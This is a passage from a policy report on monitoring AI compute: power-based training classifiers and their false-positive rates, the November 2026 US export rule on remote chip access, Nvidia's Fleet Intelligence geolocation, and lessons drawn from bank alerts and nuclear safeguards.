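Both Heim and colleagues and Ansari cite an accuracy of 95 percent from a 2022 study by Weiss and colleagues, which used the MIT Supercloud Dataset of measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues describe the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures (basic designs), while Ansari describes it as identifying AI training. A program that is good at telling architectures apart might still confuse training with inference, so 95 percent is not a safe estimate of how often a monitor would recognize a training run.

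Heim and colleagues also doubt that such results carry over to the largest clusters. In these studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and tested few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting a lawful customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 tests fit the regulatory question better. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data center chip, with up to eight GPUs in one machine. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly labeled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. Results were weaker when a classifier was trained on only one GPU model. Classifiers trained on one data center chip and tested on another stayed above 90 percent, but those trained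 on a consumer chip often fell below 50 percent on data center chips. Rahman and Tajdari report that a classifier trained on a wide range of hardware can recognize training on new kinds of chip without further adjustment.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used only the current in the power cable of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and the classifier reached 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. But their inference jobs only processed prompts and never generated text, which is a large part of what a commercial chatbot does.

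Later in the year, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own H200 recordings. The version they had also trained on examples of disguised training labeled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The version without those examples made this mistake only 2.4 percent of the time. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and he used a much smaller model, so this was not a like-for-like test. Even so, a classifier that performs very well in its developers' laboratory can flag ordinary work in another, and its published accuracy doesn't indicate whether it will.

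### What power data shows so far

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. He rightly treated this as a serious gap, since a regulator cannot responsibly act on an alarm without knowing how often it is wrong. Researchers have since begun to fill the gap, but only with laboratory measurements and simulations.

Kimpson's main experiment tested whether a chip was doing what its operator had declared. He recorded the current while an H200 generated text, read prompts or sat idle, and trained a program to flag anything that looked different. On new recordings, the program wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of five-second windows of text generation and 0.1 percent of idle time. He then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours,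 but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, which are too few to rule out a rate as high as six an hour while the chip is working.

An alarm in this system means that the work is undeclared, but not necessarily that it is training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading, so an honest customer who forgot to declare one routine job would look like a cheat. References also go out of date quickly. In a rougher check using a reference made from about four minutes of text generation, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A customer with many products would have to let the monitor record each one, probably more than once.

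Measuring power for a whole building would be less intrusive, because the monitor needs no access to individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects training from regular changes in a site's power draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. An annual energy report would not show this pattern. Requests from users arrive irregularly and do not produce it. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, provided the meter took at least two readings a second.

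All the power traces in that study were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold to produce a 1 percent false-alarm rate on simulated inference, so that figure does not measure how often a real data center would trigger the alarm. The method also detects any steady rhythm in the right range. Some chips' own power controls produce a similar cycle, and a lawful customer whose work repeats about once a second could also set off the alarm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses a power trace to derive an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place. This approach does not require guessing the type of job, but it cannot show that any hidden computing occurred.

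None of these studies measured false positives in a working data center with paying customers. All four of the 2026 detection studies also tested detection of disguised training, with weaker results against some disguises. No one has yet tested any method against a determined customer on a large commercial cluster.

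## Customer checks and chip location checks in force in 2026

At the end of 2026, data center customers faced checks much simpler than workload classification. A US export rule that took effect on November 19 requires sellers of advanced AI chips to find out who rents computing power from the foreign data centers they supply. On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring chips and estimating their location.

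### The rental gap and the rule that closes it

US export controls barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but these companies could apparently still rent them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, partly because data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

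The government responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. An interim final rule takes effect before the public comments on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this unusual credit as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

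The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It requires a license when four conditions are met:

1. Someone exports an advanced AI chip, a server containing such chips, or related software or technology, or passes it on abroad.
2. The item is going to a data center outside the United States.
3. That data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to covered companies.
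4. The exporter has "knowledge" of this.

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered, wherever it rents computing power.

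The duty continues after the sale. If a data center later starts serving covered companies above the threshold, the agency treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and whoever holds them needs a license. The seller must warn the buyer about this in advance, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions".

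A notable exception covers commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. The data center's computing power must serve only that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. To use the exception honestly, a seller has to know what kind of job the customer runs, but will usually have to rely on what the customer says.

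The rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from a US facility. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could rent the same amount in Virginia without breaking this rule. The exemption does not extend to data centers that American companies run abroad.

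### How many chips the threshold allows

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of a chip's peak speed. The agency takes the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

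The limit allows at most 757 H100s. The number is the same for 8-bit arithmetic, because the H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. National Law Review gives the equivalents for other hardware.

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
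| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This threshold is low for AI training. At 34 percent utilization, 758 H100s would take about 15 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Those chips also amount to less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have received without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued that worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but nobody ever enforced it, and the new rule formally repeals it.

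However, the old allowance applied to chips shipped to one customer, while the new threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies can use at one site or across "linked data centers". Linked data centers share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. WilmerHale's description suggests that the agency adds together the computing power available to all covered customers at those sites. If so, 95 small Chinese firms that each rent a single eight-chip server would together put a data center over the limit, although none of them could train a leading model.

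A cluster of this size is also hard to find from outside, because satellites reliably find only sites that draw more than about ten megawatts. By the rough method that Koopmanschap and Barten used, the cluster would draw less than one megawatt. The rule therefore depends on paperwork about customers.

### What a seller has to know

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, not only certainty. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding the question. Under a note to section 744.24, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge should obtain and keep information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks, and be able to give it to the agency. The checks should establish whether any customer is under "direct or indirect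 ownership or control" by people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries.

The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the expected checks also cover other kinds of ownership and control. The agency reasonably wants to stop companies from restructuring to avoid the rule. But a Singaporean startup with a Chinese investor may now have to explain its ownership to its data center operator, even if the rule doesn't limit how many chips it can rent.

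If a data center refuses to answer or cannot answer, the seller faces a "red flag". Unless the seller resolves it before going ahead, the agency presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use, and the sale needs a license. The data center might be hiding a Chinese customer, but it might also have promised its customers confidentiality, keep poor records, or fear that local privacy law forbids disclosure. The seller can ask for other evidence, apply for a license, or give up the sale.

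WilmerHale reads the rule as also applying when a permitted customer uses rented chips to train AI models for a company in an embargoed country, or to provide models to one. An identity check on the customer will not reveal this, so the data center would have to ask what the customer is building and for whom. Few customers will want to share that information.

Sellers have reason to be cautious, because overlooking a prohibited customer risks penalties, while turning away a lawful one loses only some business. Data centers do too, since they need the seller's next shipment more than they need any one small tenant. Some might well stop renting to anyone with a Chinese connection, which the rule neither requires nor discourages.

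Under an additional control, exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. To use that exclusion, the exporter must send the agency monthly reports on the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. These reports amount to a partial registry for part of the chip market, and the government can later check the chips' locations against it.

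### Does the agency have the authority?

For years, the agency told companies that its export controls did not cover renting out computing power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. The agency reasoned that export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and that a customer who logs in to a distant machine receives none of them. The old guidance, as WilmerHale quotes it, was that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

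The argument for the new rule is that it regulates hardware according to its use. Export law has long allowed the government to refuse a sale because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and serving Chinese AI developers from a data center is one such use. On this view, the agency has attached a lasting condition to the chips and has not begun licensing cloud services.

Critics can point out that the agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law when the agency issued its rule. Agencies often ask Congress to settle a doubtful point, so supporting the bill isn't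 an admission that the agency had no such power, but it makes the agency's later claim to have had much of that power all along awkward.

The agency says its new interpretation of a 2023 provision also covers past deployments. The provision, section 744.23, restricts exports of advanced chips that are "for" a company based in China. The agency now interprets this to include chips in a third country if a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power, and it says companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as a retroactive ban. Under this interpretation, a data center operator that relied on the earlier guidance could have been breaking the law for three years.

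The rule's license requirement for new shipments looks strongest legally, because it is closest to an ordinary export control. The requirement that existing data centers obtain a license to continue a service looks weakest. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify what prohibition such a license would lift. Companies may find it hard to challenge the rule in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the agency's work from most of the law businesses normally use to challenge federal rules, though they could still bring constitutional claims.

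This dispute matters for public confidence as well as for lawyers. Customers can plan around a strict but known rule more easily than around an agency that says a service is lawful and later says it never was.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool deals with a different problem. A seller's records show where it delivered the chips, but the buyer may have moved them since. Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia and the data center operator a current picture, in four steps:

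1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its own machines. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so the operator can see what it does.
2. The agent reads telemetry such as power draw, temperature, use and errors. Its access is read-only, which means that it can report on a chip but cannot change its settings or switch it off.
3. The chip provides an attestation that it is a genuine Nvidia chip with a particular identity.
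4. The service combines the reports and estimates where the chip is.

Nvidia first presented the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help customers keep large groups of chips running well. This is useful to operators because an overheating or faulty chip can delay a whole training run. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud firms outside the United States. Even if the telemetry has not changed, data that operators once shared to find broken fans can now help Nvidia decide whether they are obeying export law.

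Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a large number for a new monitoring scheme, but Nvidia sells millions of data center chips a year, so most of its chips are probably outside the tool for now. These probably include smuggled chips, the ones of most interest to an investigator, because smugglers have no reason to install the agent.

Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement. Its read-only agent cannot disable a chip, so any penalty would presumably be commercial, such as refusing further sales or technical support. Customers have a large stake in whether Nvidia would act after one missed report or after months of silence, whether it would ask for an explanation first, and when it would inform the government. Under the export rules, a location report that points to China could give Nvidia "knowledge" of a high probability of diversion, and it could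 not then safely keep supplying the buyer. An inaccurate location estimate might therefore have legal consequences for an operator that had done nothing wrong.

The tool cannot replace the rule's customer checks. If a Malaysian data center rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a license, the tool would correctly place every chip in Malaysia. Customer checks, however, do not track where the chips go, so a data center could give its supplier a flawless list of customers and then sell half the chips to a smuggler.

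### What a fast reply proves

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's software would estimate location partly from the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. This method depends on a physical limit. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

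maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, that gives a maximum distance of 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. A cheater could place the chip farther away by using radio or laser links through the air, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious monitor would set the limit at 1,500 km.

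The table shows what could be inferred using a server in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China or its large southern island, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away.

| Round trip | Limit in fiber | Limit at the speed of light in air | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in mainland China or Hainan |
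| 60 ms | 6,000 km | 9,000 km | The chip could be in Singapore or almost anywhere in China |
| No reply | None | None | The location is unknown |

Even the 10-millisecond reply cannot distinguish Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, which is only about 300 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out much of southern China, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. Several servers in different countries can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

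A slow reply is not evidence that the chip is far away. If a chip is 500 km from the server, the signal's round trip through fiber takes 5 milliseconds. If the chip takes another 20 milliseconds to produce its signature, the total of 25 gives a limit of 2,500 km, which no longer excludes Hainan. Congestion, a security gateway or an indirect cable route can also delay the reply. Anyone can delay a reply, deliberately or by accident, but it can't arrive faster than physics allows, so one fast reply is enough to clear a chip. A sensible monitor therefore repeats the test and keeps the fastest result.

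A missing reply proves even less. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or switched off for maintenance, and some customers keep sensitive systems off the internet. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips were offline on an ordinary day, 1,000 would fail to reply even if none had been moved. It would be a mistake to apply the export rule's presumption to these cases, because a company that won't name its customers has made a choice, but a chip may fail to reply only because of a faulty cable.

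The test also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A fast reply would then be good evidence only of the key's location.

### The argument over backdoors

China objected to location checks before Nvidia had announced any. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and asked for an explanation and documents about alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. In its announcement, it gave no technical evidence of a backdoor, a hidden way to access or control a device.

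In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips have backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and wrote that they should not have them. He argued that a secret means of control would help hackers and hostile states, because nobody can guarantee that only the right people will find it. He distinguished such a feature from optional software that users run with their knowledge and consent, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

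The design of Fleet Intelligence follows this distinction. The customer installs the agent, can read its code, and gives it no power to alter the chip. These choices are a good answer to the fear that the tool itself is a remote off switch. They cannot settle the wider accusation that the chips contain a backdoor, which China has not shown to be true, because the agent's published code doesn't show what the chip's built-in software does. Nvidia has no easy way to prove publicly that there is no backdoor.

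The November 2026 announcement weakens one part of Nvidia's case, because a cloud firm that must run the agent to remain a customer no longer consents in the same sense as before. The firm still knows about the agent, so the agent is not a backdoor. But a foreign government may worry less about secret code than about regular signed reports on the chips in its country going to an American company subject to American law.

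### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would turn location checks from a company's policy into a legal duty. As introduced in May 2025, it would require advanced AI chips to have a means of verifying their location before export, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security promptly if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be, was in the hands of an unauthorized user, or had been tampered with. The bill leaves much of the technical method open, so a delay test run by software might be enough.

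The location bill was still pending in mid-2026. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it, and the same is true of the Remote Access Security Act. Nvidia's new requirement could hurt the location bill's chances if lawmakers decide that the market has solved the problem, or help them if lawmakers take the tool as proof that the mandate is practical.

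The main difference is that Nvidia can change Fleet Intelligence, or its policy on who must run it, without anyone else's approval. A statute would be harder to change and would give the government information that Nvidia may now keep to itself, but it could also include limits and remedies that a private policy can omit.

### Inspectors, laboratories and a small agency

Officials can also verify exports without any new software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, set conditions for licensing the sale of some advanced chips to China. The text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of the amount sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also run rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An independent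 laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States, which confirms what is being shipped but not where it goes afterwards.

Physical inspection is the oldest method, and checking a small sample can reveal a large shortfall. Suppose 10 percent of a data center's 1,000 chips are missing. An inspector who checks 30 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^30). The inspector learns almost nothing about the customers' work. A missing chip might be away for repair, which the operator can usually prove with a shipping record.

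The agency has few people to send on inspections. Grunewald and Fist, who wrote about chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, noted that it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The new rule adds license applications, monthly reports and customer records from the same region. With so few staff, the agency understandably wants chip sellers to do most of the checking, but it will also find it hard to examine how well they do it or to notice when they refuse lawful customers.

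### Which safeguards exist

Both schemes have some limits on what they cover. The rule has a numerical threshold and an exception for recommender systems, and the agency reviews license applications case by case. Fleet Intelligence cannot alter a chip, and its telemetry excludes the customer's code and data. Both schemes offer much weaker protection to anyone wrongly suspected under them.

| Safeguard | November 2026 rule | Fleet Intelligence |
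|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A company that is refused a license can appeal within the agency; a renter whom a data center turns away cannot | None announced |
| Error reporting | No announced duty to count or publish mistaken refusals | No announced error rate for location estimates |
| Retention limits | Export regulations set a minimum of five years for keeping records, with no general maximum | None announced |
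| Outside audit | None announced for the agency or for data centers' customer checks | Outsiders can read the agent's code; no announced audit of how Nvidia uses the data |
| Public comment | Open until January 19, 2027 | None announced |

The gap in the right of appeal is likely to affect the most people. For example, a data center worried about its next shipment of chips might decline to renew its contract with a Singaporean startup that has a Chinese investor. The agency has made no decision about the startup and may never have heard of it, so the startup has nothing to appeal. The data center has only exercised its right to choose its customers, and no official count of errors will include the refusal.

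## How often monitoring flags lawful customers

Nobody can count refusals that leave no record, but a workload classifier records every customer it flags. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many of those customers will be innocent. If violations are rare, most flagged customers will be innocent, even when the classifier is accurate.

### False-positive rate, precision and base rate

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of lawful cases that it flags. Its precision, which is easily confused with that rate, is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Precision also depends on the share of violations that the monitor fails to flag (the missed-violation rate) and the share of monitored cases that are violations (the base rate). A regulator who hears of a 5 percent false-positive rate therefore can't conclude from that alone that 95 percent of the flags are right.

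Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, connects these numbers. With the detection rate defined as 1 minus the missed-violation rate:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

In an invented example, customers run 10,000 large workloads in a year, and 20 of these break a rule. A monitor catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful workloads.

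| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Lawful workloads | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 518 flags are correct, a precision of about 3.7 percent. The lawful group is so large that 5 percent of it far exceeds 95 percent of the violations. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.19 percent (19 ÷ 9,980) for false alarms to equal true ones in number.

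Researchers most often quote accuracy, which hides the problem because it combines both kinds of error. In this example, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.8 percent accurate. The 95 percent accuracy reported for jobs on MIT's computers therefore cannot be used as either rate here.

No one knows the base rate for compute violations, so the next table varies it. The detection rate stays at 95 percent.

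| Violations per 10,000 workloads | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 16% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 16% | 66% |
| 200 | 28% | 66% | 95% |

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls as more customers obey the rule it enforces, and every flag is false if nobody breaks the rule.

The same effect explains why a classifier can be much more precise in a laboratory than in service. Rahman and Tajdari measured a precision of 97.4 percent on a sample in which 867 of 1,404 runs were training. Their classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. With 20 violations in 10,000 workloads, those rates would give about 20 true alarms and 305 false ones, a precision of 6 percent. Precision would be even lower in practice, because this calculation assumes that no lawful customer is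 training a model.

### Adding a second check

A monitor can check flagged cases again before anyone acts on them. If a second check of the same quality makes its errors independently, it will confirm about 18 of the 19 true alarms and only 25 of the 499 false ones. Precision rises to about 42 percent, but the monitor misses roughly one more violation.

Two checks on the same data rarely make independent errors. Suppose both programs examine power draw, and a lawful customer's job draws power that rises and falls once a second, much as training does. If one program flags that job, the other probably will too. If half of the 499 false alarms came from such jobs, and the second check flagged all of those again, about 262 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 6 percent. A human reviewer who sees only the same power trace may not do much better.

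A more useful second check draws on different evidence, such as billing records. Suppose billing records showed that 9,500 of the 9,980 lawful workloads used too few chip-hours for a large training run. The monitor would then wrongly flag 5 percent of the remaining 480, or 24, and precision would be about 44 percent. The gain would be smaller if violators split their work among providers.

### Screening the same customers all year

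Even with a low error rate, a monitor can flag many lawful customers if it repeats the test often. Suppose it screens every customer once a week and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones each time. If the weeks are independent, it will flag about 41 percent of lawful customers at least once over a year (1 − 0.99^52).

A customer's false alarms are unlikely to be fully independent from week to week, because customers tend to run the same kinds of job. At the opposite extreme from independence, the same 1 percent of customers trigger an alarm every week and the rest never do. With 1,000 lawful customers, the monitor raises 520 false alarms a year in either case. They fall on about 407 customers if the weeks are independent, and on ten if the same customers trigger them every week. Ten customers are easier to identify and exempt, but until someone exempts them, each faces 52 alarms a year.

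Continuous monitoring can produce frequent false alarms because it repeats the test many times a day. Kimpson and colleagues' method examines a building's power draw in five-minute windows and had a 1 percent false-alarm rate on simulated data. A day contains 288 such windows, so at that rate, raising an alarm for every suspicious window would produce almost three false alarms a day at a lawful site.

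A monitor can limit false alarms by accumulating evidence across windows of monitoring data. It assigns each window a factor, which is above 1 if the window would be unusual for lawful work and below 1 if it would be ordinary. A window that ranks among the most suspicious 1 percent of lawful windows gets a factor of at least 5, while a typical one gets about 0.7. The monitor multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If lawful windows vary independently, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000 however long the monitor watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

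The rule protects customers from false alarms caused by chance, but not from those caused by lawful work that resembles training. If a job looks like training in every window, the product keeps growing, and longer observation makes a false alarm more likely. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that false alarms at a real site could be correlated, for example because the same background work runs for weeks.

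### Which lawful customers are likely to trigger alarms

Monitoring could easily flag customers who run climate simulations or molecular dynamics (calculating how atoms move) by mistake, because power data alone cannot distinguish this work from AI training, as Ansari notes. Classifiers that use more signals should do better. Rahman and Tajdari's tests included 65 scientific computing runs, but a research laboratory's own code may behave differently from a test program.

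AI companies that don't train models can also look suspicious, because some of their work can repeat the same steps in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, and large batches of work such as testing a finished model on thousands of questions.

University clusters are likely to trigger false alarms for a different reason. Many researchers share them, often under one account, and may run simulations, small training jobs and unfinished code in the same week. The university may not know in advance what all its users will run, so its declaration will often be incomplete. In Kimpson's tests, incomplete declarations triggered near-constant alarms, even when the chip was lawfully idle.

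Customer checks also produce false alarms. A firm with several layers of holding companies may be unable to show quickly who controls it. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing banks' "enhanced due diligence," which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's ultimate owners. US government records are less helpful than they might have been. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that a March 2025 rule exempted about 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report their owners.

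Some customers use confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware that the provider cannot read. A hospital might use it to protect patient records. Encryption does not hide a chip's power draw, so it does not necessarily make a power-based alarm more likely. But it makes an alarm harder to resolve, and a reviewer may mistake ordinary secrecy for a sign of guilt.

The burden of an alarm depends on which customer is flagged. A large AI developer has lawyers, and the provider will hesitate to suspend such a valuable account. In a small research group, the engineer who has to explain the job may be the only person who can keep it running.

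### Forty years of bank alerts

Banks have much more experience with flagging lawful customers. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later rules, they look for signs of money laundering, usually with software that raises alerts for staff to review. If a case still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department.

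The most detailed figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 member banks. The institute lobbies for large banks and calls the rules outdated, so it has an interest in showing that the rules waste effort. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

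These figures suggest that about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. This estimate is rough because the 4 percent is a median for some of the banks, and staff can combine several alerts in one report.

Labeling customers as risky did not narrow the search much. The banks had about 2.36 million "high risk" customers. They filed suspicious activity reports on a median of roughly 6 percent of them, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent. Screening for people and companies under US sanctions, which resembles a compute provider's check for prohibited customers, produced true matches at a median rate of 0.00004 percent, or one in 2.5 million.

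A follow-up rate does not measure precision, because police may use a report without contacting the bank or ignore a correct one for lack of time. MeriTalk, a trade publication, quotes a GAO finding that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are. In a related audit, GAO faulted the Justice Department office responsible for these statistics because it designed its report without involving the department's own data specialists.

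Government figures make the system look more useful. The IRS, the US tax agency, says almost 89 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025 had bank filings linked to the main subject. But only 11.7 percent began with such a filing. The higher figure is weak evidence that the filings help find criminals, because banks file so many of them. The ABA Banking Journal, published by a bankers' association, counted 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2024.

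The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes this kind of reporting, criticizes FinCEN's claim of more than 90 percent "effectiveness", which is the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they value the data. Its objection is sound, because an agency that receives reports for free has every reason to value them. Neither the banks nor the government has measured how many flagged customers had done anything wrong.

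The bank numbers do not predict how often compute monitoring would flag lawful customers. Large computing customers are far fewer than bank customers, so a provider could have a person review every flag carefully, which no bank can do with millions of alerts. The incentives are more comparable. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a criminal but loses only staff time if it files an unnecessary report, and the November 2026 export rule puts chip sellers in a similar position.

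### How nuclear inspectors plan for false alarms

Before they take measurements, nuclear inspectors decide how many false alarms they will tolerate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ansari recommends the IAEA's approach as a standard for securing AI hardware, and the agency's treatment of measurement error is at least as relevant.

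For each accounting period, inspectors compare a plant's books with its measured stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result at an honest plant is almost never exactly zero, because scales and chemical samples are slightly off and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors estimate how large these errors usually are, then set an alarm level that an honest plant would seldom exceed. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the false-alarm probability is usually 5 percent or less, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate.

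The choice affects what they can detect. The table assumes that someone removes 8 kg of plutonium, the amount the agency treats as significant because it could be enough for a bomb. The plants are invented, and their measurement errors follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of measurement error | False-alarm probability | Alarm level | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 5% | 6.6 kg | 64% |
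| 4 kg | 1% | 9.3 kg | 37% |
| 2 kg | 1% | 4.7 kg | 95% |

With the same instruments, fewer false alarms mean more missed thefts. Better instruments can improve both.

Nuclear inspectors treat an alarm as a reason to measure again and examine the records, not as proof of theft. In 2005, accounts for Sellafield, a British nuclear site, showed nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator attributed the gap to measurement uncertainty and said that nothing suggested a real loss.

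Compute monitors could set a false-alarm probability in advance too, but they would have more trouble keeping to it. A laboratory can measure the error in its scales by weighing a known mass many times, but there is no standard sample of lawful computing, which changes whenever a customer launches a product. Kimpson set his threshold so that his program would flag 5 percent of one set of declared recordings, but it flagged a far smaller share on his main test day and a far larger share in a rougher check on other days. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each real site from its own records of periods without training.

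A correct alarm at a nuclear plant means that plutonium is missing and something has gone wrong, whereas a correct alarm at a data center may have detected only model training, which is usually legal. Nuclear plant operators also know that inspectors are coming and have agreed procedures for resolving a discrepancy, but a cloud customer may never learn that an alarm occurred.

### Deciding which errors to accept

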